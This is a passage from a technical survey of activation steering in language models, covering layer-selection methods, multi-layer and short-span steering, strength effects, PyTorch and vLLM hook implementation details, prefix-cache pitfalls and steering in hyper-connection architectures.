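*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) scores a layer by how widely the differences between paired positive and negative examples are spread. It first standardises every coordinate so that those with large values do not dominate, then subtracts the negative example from the positive one in each pair, which gives one point per pair. The score is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines between points that connects them all. For three pairs with differences of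 (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the tree has lines of length 3 and 4, so the score is 7. *TOPOSTEER* then uses an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the layer with the highest score.

Moving all three points by the same amount leaves the score at 7, so the score ignores the mean of the differences, which is the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that better separation between the positive and negative examples lowers the score, because of the standardisation. Their theory shows that TopoSteer and the separation part of LayerNavigator can rank layers in opposite orders, but it does not show that a mean difference steers better where the individual differences vary more. It might steer worse there, since a mean represents similar vectors better than varied ones.

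They used yes-or-no questions to test the method on six personality traits and goals, such as conscientiousness and self-improvement. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that fits the trait when one layer is steered at a strength of 1. The random choice was limited to the middle third of the layers.

| Model | No steering | Random | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, direction only |
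|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons with one, two or three steered layers, but that count is only for the direction-only variant, which rescales every difference to length one before computing the tree. The standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven.

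The variant's largest gains were on Qwen2.5 3B, where it selected the last layer for all six traits. No later layers process an offset added there, so its effect on the logits of "Yes" and "No" is nearly the same for every question. "Yes" was the fitting answer in half of the pairs used to compute the vectors. If the test questions were similarly balanced, the gains may come mostly from correcting a general bias towards one answer, with little change in the trait itself.

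The paper shows a full scan of the layers for only one trait in Llama 8B. Early layers had almost no effect, layer 15 helped, and some other layers made the result worse than no steering. A broader comparison is with W2S-Multi, a 2026 method that tries candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns which layers suit which prompt. Averaged over all models, traits and numbers of layers, W2S-Multi reached 81.25 per cent and TopoSteer 78.90. The complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes with W2S-Multi and 8.4 with TopoSteer. Trying the layers therefore gave better results but took longer, although part of the advantage may come from choosing different layers for each prompt.

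For four of the six traits in Qwen2.5 3B, TopoSteer's standard version chose layer 22 or 23 of 36. These layers are at 0.63 to 0.66 of the depth, within the range that Raj's scan found for Qwen2.5 7B. Yet steering there made the fitting answer less likely for three of the four traits. The two studies tested different behaviours, but this is a reason not to reuse one model's layer in another, even within the same family.

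### One layer or several

A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three, so few people scan them all. A common shortcut is to choose several layers and add each layer's own vector there, using the same strength for all of them.

This increases the total dose more than it may seem. Because layers only add to the stream, the mean difference after layer 20 (v_20) already contains the one after layer 15 (v_15):

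v_20 = v_15 + (mean differences in what layers 16 to 20 add)

Adding both vectors puts v_15 into the stream twice. The model also responds to the first offset before the second is added, and this response may already contain part of what v_20 supplies.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, steering at a second layer usually helped and adding a third did not. When LayerNavigator chose the layers, the average over the five models was 77.7 per cent with one layer, 79.9 with two and 78.9 with three. With standard TopoSteer, it was 78.0, 79.3 and 79.4. In Qwen2.5 3B, average perplexity rose from 4.8 without steering to 9.7 with LayerNavigator's three layers. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding one layer at a time, computing new vectors from the already steered model after each step. This should avoid the double counting, but TopoSteer's three-layer average was slightly lower, at 78.8.

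*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the vectors at different layers work together. The researchers use sparse-autoencoder features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and five of Llama 3.1 8B. They link two features in neighbouring autoencoder layers if both are active on the same inputs and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. They keep the 30 links most specific to the behaviour, average the directions of the linked features at each layer, and add the resulting vectors at all these layers with the same strength.

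The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of an unwanted behaviour. A dash means no strength reduced that probability by at least 0.02 while keeping perplexity within 1.5 times its normal value.

| Model and behaviour | CAA, one layer | CAA, several layers | CircuitSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity after web text | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| Gemma, toxicity after comments | – | – | 0.072 |
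| Gemma, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.135 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | – | – | 0.057 |
| Llama, toxicity after web text | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| Llama, toxicity after comments | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Llama, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.091 |
| Llama, sycophancy | – | – | 0.156 |

The comparison puts CAA at a disadvantage because Saadatinia and colleagues applied it in the top layers (29 to 31 of 32 in Llama), whereas Raj scanned the same model and chose layers 12 to 16. Saadatinia and colleagues also ran a control with CAA at the layers that CircuitSteer uses. The reduction did not grow with more layers, perplexity rose too high at most strengths, and no strength worked for sycophancy. So the number of layers alone does not explain CircuitSteer's advantage.

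It is less clear that CircuitSteer needs several layers. A version restricted to one middle layer reduced sycophancy in Llama by 0.193 with almost normal perplexity, while the full method at the same strength reduced it by 0.128 with perplexity 1.49 times normal. The two versions tied on web-text toxicity in Llama, and the full method was better in Gemma. Inference-Time Intervention, which steers single attention heads, reduced sycophancy in Llama by 0.356, much more than CircuitSteer, but had no usable setting in three of the eight tests.

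*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (Zhao, 2026) spreads one vector over several layers while keeping the total strength fixed. The vector comes from a description of a concise speaker, and a softmax over the layers from the middle upwards sets each layer's share. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, answers averaged 199 characters without steering, 177 with the whole vector at one middle layer and 160 with the vector spread out. The difference between the two steering methods was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

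The hidden state at the last layer also moved closer to the target words. This is partly expected, because the portions added near the output have little chance to change before the last layer. The weights in this comparison were untrained, so the result supports spreading the vector in general more than any particular way of dividing it. Both of Zhao's models have fewer than a billion parameters. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, steering did not significantly shorten the answers (p = 0.22).

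### Which tokens to steer

ActAdd changes only the first few positions of the prompt, while CAA adds the vector at every position after the prompt. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) test a much shorter intervention they call Prefix Steering, which covers a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. The shortest version steers only that token. The last prompt token is a natural choice because its final hidden state produces the first token of the answer, and its edited keys and values stay in the cache for every later token.

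The idea comes from a comparison with prompting. Suppose someone adds an instruction consisting of one token p after the last input token n. In a given attention head, let w_n and w_p be e raised to the power of each token's attention score, before softmax divides by the total. The head would give the same output without the extra token if token n had

weight w_n + w_p and value (w_n v_n + w_p v_p) / (w_n + w_p)

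In the earlier attention example, the scores were 2, 1 and 0, the values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the output was (0.76, 0.33). Adding a fourth token with a score of 1 and a value of (0, 1) changes the output to (0.61, 0.47). Changing the third token's score to 1.31 and its value to (0.27, 1) instead gives the same output.

Zhu and Zhu prove that a single offset can make both changes if some direction alters the token's score without altering its value. This condition is easy to meet in a large model because a head's value has far fewer dimensions than the hidden state, so most directions have a component that doesn't affect the value.

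The offset matches the instruction's effect exactly for one query and for a family of related queries. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that family. A longer instruction, or more steered tokens, generally makes a match harder to maintain. The proof covers one head in one layer with everything else held fixed, so it does not show that steering can match a prompt throughout the model. It also relies on an offset constructed to produce the match, and there is no particular reason to expect an ordinary steering vector to resemble that offset.

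The evidence for Prefix Steering is therefore experimental, covering four models and five tasks. Zhu and Zhu used ordinary vector addition and COAST, which rotates the hidden state to a chosen angle without changing its length. Steering a short span, sometimes just one token, often kept much of the effect of steering every generated token and did less harm to general abilities. The balance between steering effect and general abilities was competitive with prompting and better in some settings. The method could also control the format of a final answer that the model writes after its reasoning, long after the steering has stopped.

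Steering a short span of tokens usually requires a higher strength. If the attention weights stay fixed, the change in a head's output is proportional to the strength multiplied by the share of attention that goes to steered tokens. If the last prompt token gets 5 per cent of the attention and the generated tokens together get 50 per cent, steering only the prompt token takes ten times the strength needed to get the same change by steering the generated tokens. The prompt token's share also tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. The effect then depends more on the text already written, which helps if the first few words set a style or format.

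Stopping early also makes it easier for the model to return to its usual behaviour, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the tests of McKenzie and colleagues. This is useful for preserving ability, but not for suppressing a behaviour throughout a long answer. Interventions can also fall between one token and all of them, as with the vectors of Heyman and Vandeputte, whose strength varies from token to token.

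### What happens as the strength rises

For small strengths, theory predicts that the loss of quality grows with the square of the strength. At large strengths, the vector eventually outweighs the prompt. Zhao measured the effects of intermediate strengths for the concise-speaker vector in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The last column gives the average rank of the target words among all tokens when the last hidden state is converted to logits, so a lower number means a stronger internal effect.

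| Strength | Average length in characters | Rank of the target words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 209 | 1,684 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 800 |
| 1.0 | 145 | 390 |
| 1.2 | 111 | 331 |
| 1.5 | 42 | 274 |

The internal measure kept improving as the strength increased, but above about 1.0 the answers were fragmentary or empty. Zhao puts the usable range at 0.3 to 1.0. Answer length is an unreliable measure here because a concise style and a collapsing model both produce short answers, so a person or another model has to judge the text.

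Perplexity can also be misleading, since repetitive text is easy to predict and scores very low. Saadatinia and colleagues accepted any perplexity from 0.01 to 1.5 times the normal value. One of their results for Llama was 0.12 times the normal value, which may well mean repetition. Khan and colleagues were stricter and discarded any answer with fewer than five tokens, with the same token more than 15 times in a row, or with a perplexity above about 148. At layer 20, this removed about 24 per cent of the data. Some failures show up only in long answers. In Raj's written tests, 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, included one that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

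An intervention can impair a model well before its text looks wrong. For the settings that met Raj's three-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6 per cent, and the increase was closely correlated with relative strength (rank correlation 0.82). Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but because the test used only 64 problems, the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 settings.

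The harm can also build up as an answer gets longer. Azizi and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without a CAA vector at strength 3. In Mistral, the KL divergence between the two grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens. This is another reason to steer only a few tokens.

Azizi and colleagues trace much of this to a small part of the vector. Along a few "sharp" directions, the loss curves steeply, so a slightly longer push can have a very different effect. They estimate the 15 sharpest directions, which takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card, and subtract the vector's components along them. This removes only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, but in Llama it cut the difference in next-token probabilities to between a quarter and a third of its original size.

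The corrected vectors did better than plain CAA in all 25 tests of generated text. In Qwen2.5, a plain CAA vector meant to increase refusals of harmful requests instead reduced the refusal rate from 78 per cent to between 36 and 44 per cent, while the corrected vector raised it to between 88 and 98 per cent. Plain CAA may have been unusually weak here, because each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, and Rimsky and colleagues advise using hundreds.

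### Estimating the strength in advance

Khan and colleagues tested whether they could predict, before steering, how much strength a sparse-autoencoder feature would need. For each feature, they averaged its cosine similarity to the 50 other features closest to it in direction. Features with higher averages tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 and −0.51 at layers 20 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, it was close to zero among the features that responded.

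Their explanation is that pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones. If the neighbouring features also promote refusal, they add to the effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times more aligned with the average refusal direction than the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. The same overlap could cause unwanted side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure.

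The correlation concerns only the order of the features, and a regression on the same measurements explained almost none of the variation in strength. The method can therefore help choose which features to try first, but finding the right strength still requires a scan. All the features in the study were selected for their link to refusal, so crowding may be a poorer guide for other behaviours, where the neighbouring features may be unrelated to the goal.

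## Inserting the offset in code

Anyone running an open model on their own machine can add an offset with a few lines of Python, without editing the model's code. The usual tool is a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever it runs a chosen module (a named part of the model, such as a decoder layer). The example below uses Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, to add a vector after decoder layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

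```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.bfloat16)

layer = model.model.layers[15]      # decoder layer 16, output h_16
v = torch.load("vector.pt")         # 4,096 numbers
delta = (4.0 * v).to(model.device, model.dtype)

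def add_offset(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (output[0] + delta,) + output[1:]
    return output + delta

inputs = tokenizer("My plan for today is", return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(add_offset, prepend=True)
try:
    ids = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=50)
finally:
    handle.remove()
print(tokenizer.decode(ids[0]))
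```

Python counts from zero, so `layers[15]` is layer 16 and its output is h_16. *Model hooks*, a page in the fastai documentation, lists a forward hook's three arguments as the layer, its input and its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. A hook that computes `output + delta` but doesn't return it changes nothing and raises no error.

The hidden states have the shape (batch, position, width), which is (1, 6, 4096) for one prompt of six tokens. Since `delta` has only 4,096 numbers, PyTorch adds it at every position of every sequence. Calling `handle.remove()` in the `finally` block detaches the hook even if generation crashes. If the hook stays attached, it also adds the offset in every later run. Running the same notebook cell twice without removing the hook attaches a second one, which doubles the offset.

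The same offset can go on the next layer's input, with a pre-hook that runs before the module does:

```python
def add_to_input(module, args):
    return (args[0] + delta,) + args[1:]

handle = model.model.layers[16].register_forward_pre_hook(add_to_input)
```

The logits are the same, because the output of `layers[15]` is the input of `layers[16]`. The last layer has no layer after it, so the pre-hook goes on the final normalisation, `model.model.norm`.

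### Prompt tokens and answer tokens

The `generate` function first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. During the next phase, called decoding, it uses the key-value cache to produce one token per pass. The hook therefore receives a tensor of shape (1, 6, 4096) once and tensors of shape (1, 1, 4096) after that.

A hook can use the sequence length, `output.shape[1]`, to tell prefill from decoding. If it adds the offset only when this length is 1, the prompt stays unsteered, but so does the first token of the answer, which comes from the last prompt position. A hook that selects position 3 by index works in prefill but fails in decoding, where the only index is 0. When prompts in a batch differ in length, the tokeniser pads the shorter ones, so the last position holds the last real token of every prompt only if the padding is on the left.

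Some methods need more information than the layer's output contains. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a fixed direction only at paragraph breaks, starting with the 256th generated token. The hook therefore needs the identity of the current token and the number of tokens generated before it. On GSM8K, the method reduced token use by 45.8 per cent and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

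### Common errors

The most common error is probably an index that is off by one. With `output_hidden_states=True`, a Transformers model also returns its hidden states. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the embedding output comes first, followed by one entry per layer. Entry 16 is therefore h_16, while `layers[16]` produces h_17. Someone who builds a vector from entry 16 and hooks `layers[16]` steers one layer too late. A short test shows where the offset arrives:

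```python
def states():
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states

plain = states()
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(add_offset, prepend=True)
steered = states()
handle.remove()

print((steered[15] - plain[15]).abs().max())
print((steered[16] - plain[16] - delta).abs().max())
```

The first number should be zero, because nothing below the insertion point changes. The second should be close to zero, because h_16 should differ by exactly `delta`. This test works best with the model loaded in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in the example, a coordinate between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of 0.0625, so rounding can remove much of a small offset.

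The test also needs `prepend=True`. Transformers records hidden states with its own forward hooks, according to *Model output tracing*, another page of its documentation. It installs them the first time a program requests hidden states, and PyTorch runs the oldest hook first. Without `prepend=True`, the library would record h_16 before the test's hook adds the offset. Entry 16 would then show no change, even though layer 17 receives the offset. The pre-hook on `layers[16]` leaves entry 16 unchanged for a similar reason, and its effect appears from entry 17 onwards.

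Hugging Face warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. A steering vector built from normalised states has the wrong magnitude for the residual stream, and the normalisation's gains have changed its direction. One can check by capturing the last layer's output with a hook and comparing entry 32 with that output before and after applying `model.model.norm`. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* always returns the last layer's output without the final normalisation, so "hidden state 32" can be a different vector in each program.

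Decoder layers in older versions of Transformers return a tuple whose first element is the hidden state, while many in newer versions return the tensor itself. The hook above handles both. Code that always edits `output[0]` in place fails when the output is a tensor, because `output[0]` is then the first sequence in the batch. With one prompt the result is still correct, but with eight prompts only the first gets the offset. Running a batch that contains the same prompt twice exposes the error, since both copies should have the same logits.

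Finally, the hook may never run. PyTorch calls hooks only when a program calls the module itself, so code that calls `layer.forward(...)` directly skips them. Compiling the model can also cause hooks to be skipped. AWS's *Tensor Capture Design* explains that `torch.compile` compiles the model on its first run, and that hooks attached before then become part of the compiled model. A hook attached later may not run. In an uncompiled model, a counter inside the hook should reach 50 when the model generates 50 tokens, with one pass for the prompt and 49 for the tokens after the first. Comparing the logits with and without a large offset shows whether the hook is working in both compiled and uncompiled models.

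### Names in three libraries

TransformerLens and NNsight are libraries for research on model internals. TransformerLens gives each site in the model its own name. NNsight wraps the Transformers model and keeps its module names, so a user can read or assign a module's `.input` and `.output` inside a `trace` block. In the table, `layer` again stands for `model.model.layers[15]`, the 16th decoder layer of a Llama model.

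| Site | Transformers | TransformerLens | NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input, h_15 | Input of `layer` | `blocks.15.hook_resid_pre` | `layer.input` |
| Attention output, a_16 | First output of `layer.self_attn` | `blocks.15.hook_attn_out` | `layer.self_attn.output[0]` |
| Stream between the sublayers | Input of `layer.post_attention_layernorm` | `blocks.15.hook_resid_mid` | `layer.post_attention_layernorm.input` |
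| Feedforward output, m_16 | Output of `layer.mlp` | `blocks.15.hook_mlp_out` | `layer.mlp.output` |
| Layer output, h_16 | Output of `layer` | `blocks.15.hook_resid_post` | `layer.output` |

If the layer returns a tuple, the NNsight name for its output becomes `layer.output[0]`.

The third row is easy to misuse in Transformers and NNsight. The input of `post_attention_layernorm` is the right place to read the stream between the sublayers, but the layer has already saved a reference to the stream by then, so a hook that returns a new tensor there changes only what the feedforward sublayer receives. A constant offset for the stream should go on the attention output instead, which in a standard pre-norm layer is equivalent to adding it to the stream between the sublayers.

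The name `post_attention_layernorm` is also misleading. In Llama, this module normalises the input to the feedforward sublayer. Gemma 2 uses sandwich norm, and its module of the same name normalises the attention output before the model adds it to the residual stream, so the offset belongs on that module's output.

### The split residual in vLLM

Models that serve many users at once usually run on an engine such as vLLM, which combines tokens from different requests into one forward pass. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the engine flattens these tokens into one tensor of shape (tokens, width). If one request is prefilling a five-token prompt and two others are decoding one token each, the tensor for a model of width 4096 has shape (7, 4096). Adding `delta` to this tensor steers all three requests. `output[:, -1]`, which selects the last position in Transformers,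 here selects the last coordinate of every token.

*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for interpretability research, avoids this by looking up where each request's tokens begin and end, then adding a vector only to the rows of the request that specifies it. In the example, the boundaries are 0, 5, 6 and 7.

Each layer also returns two tensors instead of one. In vLLM's source code for Llama models, a layer returns the newest feedforward output and the residual accumulated before it. In the notation used here, these are

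m_l and s_l = h_(l−1) + a_l

and the hidden state is their sum, h_l = m_l + s_l. The next layer's normalisation takes both tensors, adds them, and returns the sum along with its normalised copy. Other engines do the same. Modular's *RMSNormResidualAdd* performs the addition and the normalisation in a single GPU operation, which saves reading the sum back from memory. After the last layer, the final normalisation adds m_L.

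A constant offset δ can go into either tensor, because

(m_l + δ) + s_l = m_l + (s_l + δ) = h_l + δ

Adding δ to either tensor gives the next layer the same sum and the same normalised copy, apart from rounding. Adding it to both would double the offset. The tuple branch of the hook above happens to be correct here because it changes only the first tensor, but code that reads the first tensor as the hidden state is wrong because it gets only m_l.

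An edit that depends on the hidden state needs both tensors. Vitenko's edit, for example, scales the offset by the length of the state:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ N

Here N is a direction of length one and α is the relative strength. Suppose m = (3, 0) and s = (0, 4), so h = m + s = (3, 4) has length 5. With α = 1, the added vector should have length 5. A hook that uses only m adds a vector of length 3, and one that edits each tensor separately adds a total length of 3 + 4 = 7. The hook has to compute m + s first, and can then add α ‖m + s‖ N to either tensor.

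Linear edits are an exception, because they can treat the two tensors separately. Removing the part of the state along a direction f gives the same sum either way:

(m − (m · f) f) + (s − (s · f) f) = h − (h · f) f

This still requires editing both tensors. Removing the direction only from m would leave everything that earlier layers had added along it.

Programs that store hidden states for later use need to copy them. The normalisation code in vLLM may reuse the memory of its input tensors, so a saved reference could point to different numbers by the time the program reads it.

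### Steering inside a CUDA graph

Starting each GPU operation from Python takes time, so serving engines record the operations of a whole pass once, as a CUDA graph, and replay them for later passes. Python code does not run during the replay, so an ordinary hook has no effect. The hook works again if the model runs in eager mode, where Python starts every operation, but the model then runs more slowly.

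Blum and colleagues found that steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with NNsight increased the time between generated tokens by 154 per cent compared with vLLM without steering. TransformerLens increased it by 443 per cent. Their own system, OrigaMI, which records the steering operation as part of the graph, increased it by 1.2 per cent. The two large increases come mostly from losing vLLM's optimisations, not from the addition itself.

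A recorded graph has fixed tensor shapes and memory addresses, but the numbers stored at those addresses can change. The graph can therefore contain an operation such as

h_t + c_t v

for every token t, and read the strength c_t from a fixed place in memory. Before each pass, the engine writes the strengths for the current requests there, with zero for any request that should stay unsteered. OrigaMI uses a similar table with one bit for each request and intervention.

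Not every edit is easy to fit into a graph. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a steering framework built on vLLM, is about as fast as OrigaMI when it adds a single vector. For more complex edits, it splits the graph and runs Python code between the parts. Blum and colleagues found that this lowers throughput by up to 39 per cent.

In 2026, IBM's plugin for vLLM switched from PyTorch hooks to operations built into the CUDA graph. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of 4 November. The plugin's main components are workers, which are classes that vLLM loads through the `worker_extension_cls` setting into the process controlling each GPU. One worker records hidden states, one records queries and keys, and one steers the model. All three use the CUDA graph by default, and ordinary PyTorch hooks remain available only in eager mode.

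A configuration file sets the steering worker's method, strength, layers and vector location. Each request can override these settings, so two users of the same server can steer at different strengths, or not at all. Programs written for the earlier version need some changes because the main class is now `MiaLLM` instead of `HookLLM` and the plugin requires vLLM's newer "V2" model runner. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown in decoding as small, but they advise hooking as few sites as possible because each one adds to the time and memory used.

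### Several GPUs

Large models often do not fit on one GPU. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs, so with four GPUs, each computes a quarter of the attention heads and a partial sum of the sublayer output. An all-reduce operation then adds the partial sums and gives every GPU the full result. Since every GPU then has the same hidden states, *vLLM-Lens* reads them from only one, but it adds steering vectors on all of them.

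Adding the offset on only one GPU after the all-reduce would make the copies differ, and only that GPU's heads and neurons would receive the offset in the next sublayer. Adding it on all four GPUs before the all-reduce is also wrong, because the total is then a_l + 4δ. Comparing a small model's logits on one GPU and on four is a simple test for these errors. Edits to single heads are more complicated, since the program has to find which GPU holds the head. With pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different GPUs, only the GPUs that hold the chosen layer need the hook.

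Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered models of up to 70 billion parameters on four GPUs with the key-value cache enabled. The exact insertion site is hard to reproduce from the text, which calls it "post-LayerNorm" but also describes adding the vector to the attention output. The caption of their throughput comparison contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured ones, so those speeds are not reliable.

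### Reusing a cache from another setting

Many requests to a server begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. With prefix caching, vLLM stores the keys and values for this text and reuses them when another request starts with the same tokens. According to *Customize prefix caching*, an answer on vLLM's forum, the mechanism is designed around token IDs. It therefore treats two requests with the same tokens but different steering settings as identical, unless the steering software adds something to distinguish them.

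Suppose one request steers a shared prompt with c = 4 and the next uses the same prompt with c = 0. The second request can reuse keys and values computed with the first one's offset, so its answer may be steered anyway. In the opposite order, the steered request reuses keys and values computed without the offset. The model does not process those prompt tokens again, so the offset is not added to them and steering is weaker than intended.

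Steering only the answer does not fully avoid the problem. In a conversation, the first answer becomes part of the next prompt, and the engine may still have the steered keys and values for that answer after the user has turned steering off. The same can happen in Transformers if a program passes `past_key_values` from a steered run to an unsteered one.

Blum and colleagues list this as a limitation of OrigaMI, which cannot yet run different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix. Ko and colleagues do not discuss prefix caching, so users of vLLM Hook should test for this problem. The safest solution is to switch prefix caching off, but this means processing shared prompts again for each request. vLLM also accepts a `cache_salt` string with each request and reuses cached prefixes only between requests with the same salt. The salt is meant to protect privacy, but using a different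 one for each combination of vector, layer, position and strength should also prevent requests with different steering settings from sharing cached prefixes.

To test a server, one can send a steered request and then an unsteered one with the same long prompt, and compare the second request's logits with those from a freshly started server. Small rounding differences are normal, but a difference that grows with the first request's steering strength means the second request is reusing cached values computed with the offset.

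## Models that replace the single residual stream

Several large models released in 2026 do not keep a single running sum per token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses hyper-connections, which carry four interacting vectors for every token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which store earlier outputs separately and give each sublayer a weighted mixture of them. In both designs, an added offset is not guaranteed to reach later layers with a weight of one, so its effect depends much more on the insertion point.

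### Hyper-connections

A model with hyper-connections, which date from 2024, holds n vectors of width d at each token position instead of one. These vectors are its streams, and n is usually four. With the streams as the rows of a matrix X, every sublayer applies this update:

X_next = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

F is an ordinary attention or feedforward sublayer, including its normalisation. The read map H_pre has one number per stream and combines the streams into F's single input vector. The write map H_post also has one number per stream, which sets how much of F's output that stream gets. The mixer H_res is an n by n matrix that blends the existing streams.

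The rule is easier to follow for one stream. Let x_i be stream i, M_ij an entry of the mixer, and r_j and w_i the read and write weights. Then:

new x_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j + w_i F(Σ_j r_j x_j)

With one stream and M, r and w all equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update. The sublayers still work at width d, so four streams add little computation, but the hardware must move about four times as much data between sublayers.

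The mixer accounts for most of the benefit. In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that adding a learned mixer alone lowered the training loss by 0.022. Adding learned read and write maps brought the total reduction to 0.027.

It also causes the main problem. Between two distant sublayers, the streams are multiplied by all the mixers in between, and nothing in the original design limits the product of those mixers. If each mixer enlarged the streams by 10 per cent, 86 mixers would enlarge them about 3,600-fold. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues measured a gain of up to 3,000, and the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps.

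### The manifold constraint

Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every mixer doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and each row and column sums to one. The "manifold" in the name is the set of all such matrices.

Each row sums to one, so every new stream starts as a weighted average of the old ones and mixing cannot make it longer than the longest of them. Mixing also preserves the sum of the streams, because each column sums to one. Both properties hold across any number of layers, since the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. The error signal travels backwards through the same matrices, so the constraint also stabilises training.

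To build a mixer, the model computes a matrix from the current streams, raises e to the power of each entry to make it positive, and then alternately rescales the columns and the rows to sum to one. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds. Each round ends with the rows, so the row sums are exact but the column sums are only close to one. Over many layers, the largest gain in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6.

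The constrained version, mHC, kept the benefits of hyper-connections. On GSM8K, the model scored 46.7 with ordinary residual connections, 53.2 with unconstrained hyper-connections and 53.8 with mHC. Training with mHC took 6.7 per cent longer than with ordinary connections.

### An offset in a model with several streams

Suppose a program adds an offset u_j δ to each stream j, where δ is a fixed vector and u_j is a number. If the maps stay fixed, the mixer turns the list of numbers u into Mu. The mixer can move the offset between streams but cannot rotate it, because it only multiplies whole vectors by numbers and adds them.

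If every stream gets the full offset, u is (1, 1, 1, 1). Each row of M sums to one, so Mu = u and the offset passes through every mixer unchanged. Adding δ to every stream is the closest equivalent of adding it to an ordinary residual stream.

If only stream j gets the offset, Mu is column j of the mixer. The offset spreads to other streams, but its total over all of them stays at δ because the column sums to one. With two streams and a mixer that gives each stream 90 per cent of itself and 10 per cent of the other, an offset on the first stream splits as follows:

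(1, 0) → (0.9, 0.1) → (0.82, 0.18) → …

After ten such mixers, the shares are about 0.55 and 0.45. With four streams and thorough mixing, each would end up with δ/4.

In reality the maps depend on the streams, so the offset changes them too. Let E be the matrix of added vectors and M′ the mixer that the model computes after the edit. Mixing then changes the streams by

M′(X + E) − MX = M′E + (M′ − M)X

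The last term, which is new, redistributes the original contents of the streams, so even an offset on all four streams no longer passes through unchanged. But the columns of M and M′ all sum to one, so the last term sums to zero across the streams, and the total of the offset is conserved whether or not the mixer responds to it. The 20 rounds leave the column sums slightly off from one, so for an offset on a single stream the total is only approximately conserved.

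These results cover only what the mixers carry forward, which corresponds to the direct effect in an ordinary model. The sublayers still respond to the offset, and each receives it through its own read map as (Σ_j r_j u_j) δ. The table illustrates this for two sublayers, with invented numbers and no mixing. The early sublayer has read weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02, and the late one has 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6.

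| Where the program adds δ | Multiple of δ in the early sublayer's input | Multiple of δ in the late sublayer's input |
|---|---|---|
| All four streams | 1 | 1 |
| First stream only | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Fourth stream only | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Output of a preceding sublayer, with write weights 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

In an ordinary pre-norm layer, adding a constant to the feedforward output gives the same result as adding it to the layer output. This equality fails here because, as the last row shows, the write map multiplies an offset on a sublayer output by a different number for each stream. These numbers can change from token to token, and in mHC they lie between 0 and 2.

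An offset added to the combined vector that a sublayer receives affects that sublayer's output, but the offset itself is not carried forward because the model does not write the combined vector back to the streams. In an ordinary model, a decoder layer's input is the residual stream itself, so a program that steers layer inputs needs to target the full set of streams in a multi-stream model.

A hook on the whole state may work without modification. If the code stores the streams in a tensor of shape (batch, position, 4, 4096), adding a `delta` of 4,096 numbers applies it to all four streams. If the code joins the streams into one vector of 16,384 numbers, the same addition raises an error.

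### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

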